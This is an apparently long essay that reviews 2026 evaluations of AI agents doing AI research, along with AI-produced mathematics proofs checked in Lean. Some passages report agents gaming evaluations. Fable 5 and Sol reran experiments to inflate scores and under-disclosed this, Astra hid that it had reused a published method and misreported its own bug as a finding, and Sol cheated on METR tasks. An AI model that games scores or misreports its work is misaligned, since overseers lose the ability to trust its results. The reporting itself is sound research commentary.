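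*RE-Bench* also counted the best of several attempts, but for both people and agents. In InnovationEval, the agents used reruns to make a method look better than the baseline, and transcripts show that both models recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or already existed. Owen and Bye were unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the cause, a person has to check every result, which reduces the benefit of having an agent do the research.

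Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both showed signs of having memorized details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, but its write-up didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments with negative results. Epoch AI gave a third model, Fable 5, the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original score. Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck.

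This is strong evidence that these agents couldn't reproduce one particular success, but weaker evidence about how they compare with people in general. SDPO worked well enough to publish. Many researchers look for better training methods, and most of their ideas presumably fail, so matching SDPO is a higher standard than matching what a typical researcher would find with 3,000 GPU-hours. The agents were also compared with a finished paper, not with people who attempted the task under the same conditions. This objection applies less to the results from models that knew the paper, since a competent researcher who has a paper in hand can often get its method to work, but those results still concern a single method.

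### Open-ended projects

Unlike InnovationEval, an open-ended project has no number to raise, and the researcher must decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to start over. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues devised "shadow evaluations" to test agents on such projects, and reported the first two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* in August 2026. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the result as they would a conference submission.

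An alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. In 2025 a workshop's reviewers scored one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system above the acceptance threshold, and another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript. But acceptance depends heavily on luck. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

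Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. After trial runs with several models, they chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the model), further credits for GPUs, its own virtual computer and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agent's results.

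| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The reviewers objected more to the agents' choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, than to a lack of originality. R&D World quotes one reviewer, David Africa: "The experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand." The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, and the reviewers gave them some credit for new datasets and methods.

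Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures. The most basic was that the agents misjudged what a publishable answer requires. They rejected their initial hypotheses based on small datasets they had selected by hand or made up. They then presented these negative results as substantive findings, although the experiments were too small to detect much.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Their instructions told them to have drafts reviewed by other AI systems, and over dozens of rounds those reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews had already pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers found, but the agents added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. A third, closely related failure was ineffective backtracking. The agents tried several directions early on and corrected small mistakes throughout, but they gave up their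 most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards.

The agents also underused their resources. They rushed through their initial exploration in a few hours and finished early with less than half of the API budget spent, even though they could see their spending and were encouraged to use the rest. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concluded from a different set of agent-written papers that computing power was not the bottleneck. Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions, ignoring rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Neither of their papers met the conference's technical requirements.

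A poor scaffold might have caused some of these failures, so the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and API budgets. Nearly all of the failures recurred, so they were probably not specific to OpenClaw or to one company's model, though another scaffold might still help.

Two rejections alone can't establish a low success rate, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The low scores and the similar failures in the repeat are more informative because they suggest that the agents were not close to succeeding.

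The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The AI reviewers had no approach of their own to prefer, and they didn't recommend acceptance either. A more serious limitation is that no person worked on the questions under the agents' conditions. The human authors took months, while the agents had six days. More time might have helped, but the agents stopped before using all the time they had, so the deadline is a poor explanation for their failure.

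### Optimizing without inventing

Tests with automatic scores are much cheaper to repeat, so researchers can use them to compare many models. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. Their evaluation, AutoResearchEval, used about $100,000 worth of AI. The agent had two to 12 hours per task to improve a working but deliberately mediocre program. A scoring program rated the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution.

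To find out where in the research process the agents fell short, Li and colleagues also calculated three scores from the record of each run. *Solution framing* was high if the agent found a strong solution early. *Execution* was high if its changes ran and gave correct results. *Feedback control* was high if the agent kept its best result and recovered quickly when a change made things worse.

| | Range across the seven models | Average on the model development tasks |
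|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | 0.473 to 0.612 | – |
| Execution | 0.880 to 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Feedback control | 0.772 to 0.928 | 0.743 |

Every model scored well on execution. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average final score (0.739) and the highest execution score. Scores for solution framing were lower and varied more, although the three scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable. On the seven model development tasks, the part of the test closest to AI research proper, the agents' changes almost always ran, but the agents had more trouble keeping their gains.

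Li and colleagues used language models to judge the novelty of solutions, because novelty can't be calculated from a record of scores. They took the best of the three runs for each combination of model and task, which gave 252 solutions. The judges classed three of them, or about 1%, as new approaches. The strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques. Li and colleagues therefore described current agents as "engineering optimizers" rather than fully autonomous researchers.

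That description fits what the agents did, but it doesn't show that they were unable to do anything else. An agent that can raise its score with a known technique has no reason to invent a new one, and a good human engineer would probably use the known technique too. The 1% figure also has no human equivalent to compare it with. Language models may also be poor judges of novelty. The research institute Ai2 considered this question open enough to build a benchmark for such judges, introduced in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026).

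Tasks that require new methods are a fairer test of invention. *MLS-Bench* (2026) contains 140 tasks in which an agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. It reports that agents remain far from reliably surpassing methods designed by people, and that they find tuning easier than inventing. These results support Li and colleagues' conclusion, and they don't depend on what agents do when a known technique is enough.

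AI agents may also be getting better at invention faster than these results suggest. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes, and much of their improvement came from shortening the training schedule, but Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas. Li and colleagues ran their tests in June and early July 2026 on models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so their figure for novelty may already be too low for the best models.

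### Newer models

Companies have released new models faster than researchers can run long evaluations. The published results of the tests described so far do not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading public models in late 2026. The closest evidence comes from the work of Epoch AI's staff.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

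The criteria that the models missed may be the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the work. The models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text the models under study could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code ran, but Astra reported the failures caused by its own design error as an important finding about those models' abilities.

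Epoch AI repeated the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. This is the most recent result, but it is only indirect evidence that AI falls short at AI research. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, and designing a chart is not AI research. Planning projects and running experiments on models are much closer to it.

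Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If researchers remove each task once AI can do it, AI will fall short on the test for as long as any tasks remain. The average score on such a test is a poor measure of how much of the whole job AI can do.

Cheating makes some results hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts in which Sol cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

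METR nevertheless concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but the conclusion agrees with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which it judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Full automation is a much higher standard than matching one researcher, so neither judgment alone shows that Sol is worse than a human researcher.

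The human standard varies across the tests as much as the models do:

| Test | Models | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Experts under the same conditions |
| PostTrainBench | Opus 4.6 and others | Teams that trained the same models |
| AutoResearchEval | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and five others | Solutions by experts |
| Shadow evaluations | Opus 4.8, with one repeat on GPT-5.6 Sol | Papers fit for a top conference |
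| InnovationEval | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with knowledge of the paper | One published discovery |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, October | Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and four others | Work acceptable from an employee |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, November | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others | Work acceptable from an employee |

Only *RE-Bench* tested people and agents under the same conditions, and the models it tested are two years old. The poor results are therefore weaker evidence that current models can't replace experts than their number might suggest. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than 60 tasks, including many that none of these tests covers, such as monitoring large training runs. Agents could be better or worse at those.

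### Engineering, judgment and invention

Across the tests, agents did best at research engineering. In the shadow evaluations they did all the engineering without human help, and in AutoResearchEval even the weakest model's changes usually ran and gave correct results. Agents did noticeably worse at programming graphics chips than at model development, but an inability to write code or run experiments can't explain most of the failures.

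InnovationEval seems to contradict this, because models that knew how SDPO worked still couldn't match it. This may be because making a method work takes more than implementing it. When an experiment gives a poor result, the researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the settings need adjusting. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after several poor results, although the published paper shows that the method works. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the opposite mistake and kept going with approaches that their own reviewers had repeatedly rejected.

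This kind of judgment matters much less when there is a score. In AutoResearchEval, an agent that made its program worse could see the score fall and return to an earlier version, and the agents usually recovered at least part of what they had lost. Open-ended projects have no such signal. Poor judgment and poor backtracking in these projects are the best-supported part of the shortfall, though the sample is small.

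The evidence on invention is more mixed. Agents rarely produced new methods in AutoResearchEval and fell short of human designs in *MLS-Bench*, and Sol's best result in InnovationEval seems to have come from existing work. But reviewers in the shadow evaluations rated the agents' originality no lower than the rest of their work, and Fable had new ideas in the image-classifier contest, while slightly older models had none. Poor judgment may explain some of the apparent lack of invention, since an agent that has good ideas but can't tell which ones its experiments support will produce few discoveries.

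## Evidence that AI does better at AI research than those tests show

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared recent models with experts under equal conditions, as *RE-Bench* had done with older models. It tested one part of AI research, choosing experiments, and the best model outperformed the experts. The premise that AI falls short at AI research is therefore false for at least some of the work. Evidence that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic is harder to interpret, because AI can make researchers much more productive without being able to replace them.

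### Choosing experiments

TasteVal sets the research problem in advance, so it measures only two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting their results. It separates taste from coding, since a model that writes better code can get better results from the same ideas. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The second agent is not told whether a person or a model designed the experiment.

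The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn them in training, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that one, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. A program then scores how well that model predicts clean text in each language.

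Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The researcher could see a score for each submission, but the final result came from separate, hidden data.

Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, attempted the tasks with the same budgets and coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn first paid each expert to spend four to 16 hours reading up on the field. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

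Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently a model used its computing time:

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if the model took 20 hours to reach the final score that the expert took all 40 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval included 1, so it may be no better than the best expert.

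The comparison favored the humans in one respect, because it measured a model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, at an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

The main weakness is the small number of tasks. A model's multipliers often differed enormously between tasks, which is why the intervals are so wide. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend: the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

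A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's final result was 2.3 times as good. The sudden change is in how soon models reach a given score. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

*TasteVal* also compares models with human experts on novelty, which AutoResearchEval did not. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component absent from the published literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either; 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed the structure of a component. A lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish models from experts on short tasks like these, though the experts might invent more if they had months.

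### Why good experiments don't guarantee a good paper

Reviewers rejected both of Opus 4.8's papers in the shadow evaluations. In TasteVal, however, its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.78, so it chose experiments about as efficiently as the best expert. The length of the work can't explain the difference, since TasteVal's 120-hour limit is close to the six days the agents had for their papers. Having to write the code as well doesn't seem to explain it either. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code, its multiplier was 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.84.

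A more likely explanation is that TasteVal provides a reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and told the model only that a hidden metric existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the experiment can't show whether people would have coped better than the models without them.

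Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and those results often predicted the final score poorly. An open-ended project is harder still, because it has no score at all, even a hidden one.

Mistakes in interpreting results also matter more in a paper than in TasteVal. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In TasteVal, a researcher who mistakes luck for progress wastes some computing time, and later scores may expose the error. A paper reports the mistaken conclusion as its finding, and reviewers will object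 to it, as they did in the shadow evaluations.

TasteVal therefore refutes the premise that AI falls short at AI research, but only for work in which someone else has chosen the problem and a program can score the answer. Its tasks also need much less computing power than research at a leading AI company.

### An experiment with weaker supervision

Agents have also done well on a research problem that an AI company wanted to solve for its own purposes. Developers may eventually have to train models more capable than the people supervising them. To study this in advance, researchers have a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one, and look for methods that bring out the stronger model's full ability despite the flawed supervision.

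In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic by Wen and colleagues, a team of agents searched for such methods. According to Clark, a researcher gave the agents a direction, and they then worked on their own and beat the score of a method that people at Anthropic had designed. However, the experiment was fairly small, and the techniques did not carry over to a production model.

This result goes further than TasteVal because the agents produced methods that outperformed a human one on a current research question. In InnovationEval, agents failed to match a published technique, but the two results are compatible because beating a baseline is easier than matching one of the better ideas in the literature. A person still chose the problem and the direction, and the agents had a score to improve. The failure to carry over to a production model is a serious limitation, especially for AI research, where people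 usually test ideas at small scale in order to use them at large scale.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

If AI were contributing a lot to AI research, AI companies should be improving their models faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic is doing so. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

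According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability based on benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

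METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to add computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

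software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. The extra labor alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. How much this lowers AI's share depends on how much research compute Anthropic added.

The kind of work AI did matters more than its exact share to the premise that AI falls short at AI research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR's assessment therefore supports both a large acceleration and the premise that AI falls short at whole jobs.

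### Helping researchers and replacing them

Paleka's post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI can be bad at AI research and still speed it up. A large research project depends on abilities that companies don't know how to train, such as taste and coming up with ideas. But researchers also spend much of their time turning instructions into code, fixing failed runs, looking for bugs and watching for anomalies in data. Companies already know how to train models for these tasks, so AI can take them over without any new advance in machine learning. Researchers then find out sooner whether their ideas work.

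Suppose researchers' time is the only constraint, and AI instantly does a fraction p of their work. They can then finish 1/(1 − p) times as many projects. AI that does half of the work doubles their output, and AI that does 80% multiplies it by five, though every project still needs a person. An acceleration like the one METR found could therefore come from AI that falls well short of doing the whole job.

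In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how coding agents affect the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. In one of its models, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. These figures assume that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which may overstate AI's effect. They also leave out any help with tasks other than coding.

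Workers' own estimates are lower but rising. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR asked about value separately from speed because people may use AI to quickly do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

Paleka's title overstates the point a little. If AI can't do some essential part of research, people's time will eventually limit the acceleration. Poor autonomous research is therefore some evidence about how far the acceleration can go, but much weaker evidence about how fast a company is moving now. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes Anthropic has already crossed the safety threshold of AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. A company could cross that threshold while people still did indispensable parts of the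 research.

Epoch AI's list of more than 60 tasks in AI research makes the division of labor more precise. It groups the tasks into six categories. The one for running systems, for example, includes keeping large computer clusters working and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Gives occasional help that doesn't change how people work |
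| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the output |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

If a job has 60 tasks and AI is rated 4 on 50 of them and 1 on the other ten, its average rating is 3.5, and it does most of the work on most of the tasks. But the company still needs people to do the other ten tasks and supervise the 50. Even a rating of 5 on every task might not remove the need for people, because a researcher also has to connect the tasks, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

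Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective, and some of the tasks may become unnecessary. For example, if agents can share information in other ways, they won't need to write summary memos. A list based on how people work may therefore overstate what AI has to learn before it can do AI research on its own.

### Why a failed test may not show inability

A model may fail a test because of its scaffold. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold for Opus 5.0 so that the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It then searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty interval included zero, and the total cost rose by 53%. A similar change might help the agents in the shadow evaluations, which left more than half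 of their API budget unspent.

Results also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains among public models and growing difficulty in measuring them. If TasteVal's recent trend applied to other tests, a result from six months ago would predate a fourfold increase in efficiency.

Developers can also limit what their public models do. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes measures that restrict the model's help with frontier model development. Those measures could have affected Fable 5's result in InnovationEval, but they can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results there or the poor results of Sol and Opus 4.8 in the shadow evaluations.

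In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both declined one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, and scoring every model on the other seven tasks barely changed either result. The refusals may have been unrelated to limits on AI research, since at least one task involved adversarial prompts, which could also trigger an ordinary safeguard against misuse. A restriction that weakened a model's answers without an open refusal would be harder to detect, so Sol's poor result in InnovationEval is better evidence of inability than Fable 5's.

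The public record may also leave out AI's best work, since companies keep some methods secret and have stronger models than the ones they release. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. If an agent had discovered an important training method, it would probably have fallen into one of these categories.

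Anthropic has also been more cautious in public than in private. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document said the speed-up plausibly did exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

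Secrecy is a good reason to discount the absence of published discoveries, but it doesn't show that AI has made any. METR saw much of the confidential evidence and found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. This is probably the best available evidence that the shortfall is real inside a leading company. However, it covers only one company, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

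### The moving human standard

Comparing AI with people is becoming harder because researchers now use AI themselves. METR's trials with open-source software developers illustrate the problem. In early 2025, tasks took developers 19% longer when they used AI. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the original study and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gains may be much larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the trial. Developers had to do some of their work without AI, so some declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

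TasteVal barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is therefore relative to experts working without help that many of them could get in their normal jobs. An expert who consulted Opus 5.5 might have done better than either the expert or the model alone.

AI working alone can hardly ever beat a researcher with full access to AI, because a researcher who recognizes that the AI is better at a task can hand the task over and get the same result. If that researcher is the human standard, AI falls short for as long as people add anything at all, even if it outperforms every researcher who works without it. This standard is sensible for a company deciding whether it still needs researchers, but it makes the premise that AI falls short at AI research almost automatically true.

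It also weakens the argument's conclusion, which has to use the same standard. A mathematician with access to AI can likewise match AI alone, and can do better by contributing anything useful. If the standard is AI-assisted researchers, AI could prove theorems that no unaided mathematician could prove and still not count as human-level in mathematics.

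## Mathematics and other fields where answers are cheap to check

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the argument's conclusion that AI is not human-level in any field of research. During 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians could quickly confirm the answers with a proof checker. But people chose the problems, guided the work for months in one case, and don't yet understand some of the proofs. The results therefore refute the argument under some meanings of "human-level" but not others.

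### Four results

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighboring points to different places. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends *all* points to different places, so one can always work back from the output to the input. The model found a map that has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

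Such a map is hard to find but easy to check. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and substitute the three points. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has built much of his career around Lean, said that the result had already been verified in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. People contributed mainly by choosing the problem, which Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested to Alpöge.

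In August Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

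Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The new bound was a by-product of this failed attempt. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean proof.

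On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, this time after working on it with Claude for months. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes proposing to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and finding the right setting to try the same combination for the hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

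In December OpenAI posted six papers, credited to an unnamed internal model, that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them that is continuous in both directions. Smooth equivalence also requires the correspondence to be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth, although its inverse, the cube root, becomes infinitely steep at zero. The conjecture is that any space topologically equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is false.

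One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, but a quick calculation can't confirm that a sphere is exotic, as it can confirm the Jacobian counterexample. A proof has to rule out every possible smooth correspondence with the ordinary sphere. The papers do this with invariants, which are quantities or mathematical objects that must agree if two spaces are equivalent. One proof uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool for telling knots apart. Another counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. OpenAI's model also wrote this proof in Lean. The mathematician Kim Morrison had helped develop the approach behind the Khovanov proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) invites readers to have their own AI systems work on a Lean version of that proof.

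Beyond these four problems, OpenAI released 372 results on October 6 that solve or make substantial progress on open problems. The company says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the results span most broad areas of mathematics and that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved.

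### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. That is probably more than people had ever written in the language, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Volunteers nevertheless verified it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

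1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted a version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code has to compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not one that merely resembles it. Two independent tools confirmed that the statements were identical.
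4. Every step has to be valid. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The fourth check has become more important now that AI writes the proofs. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to approve each step, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who created one of the two formally verified checkers, has not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. But *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in newly found bugs, which made independent checkers more valuable.

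A second attempt at the Riemann hypothesis shows how much less work it takes to check a Lean proof than one written in ordinary prose. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Four days later, mathematicians were still working through it, though they had already accepted the Lean proof, which is hundreds of times as long.

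Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Experts had vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but most open problems have no vetted version. OpenAI released complete Lean proofs for 42% of its October results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

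### Codes and ciphers

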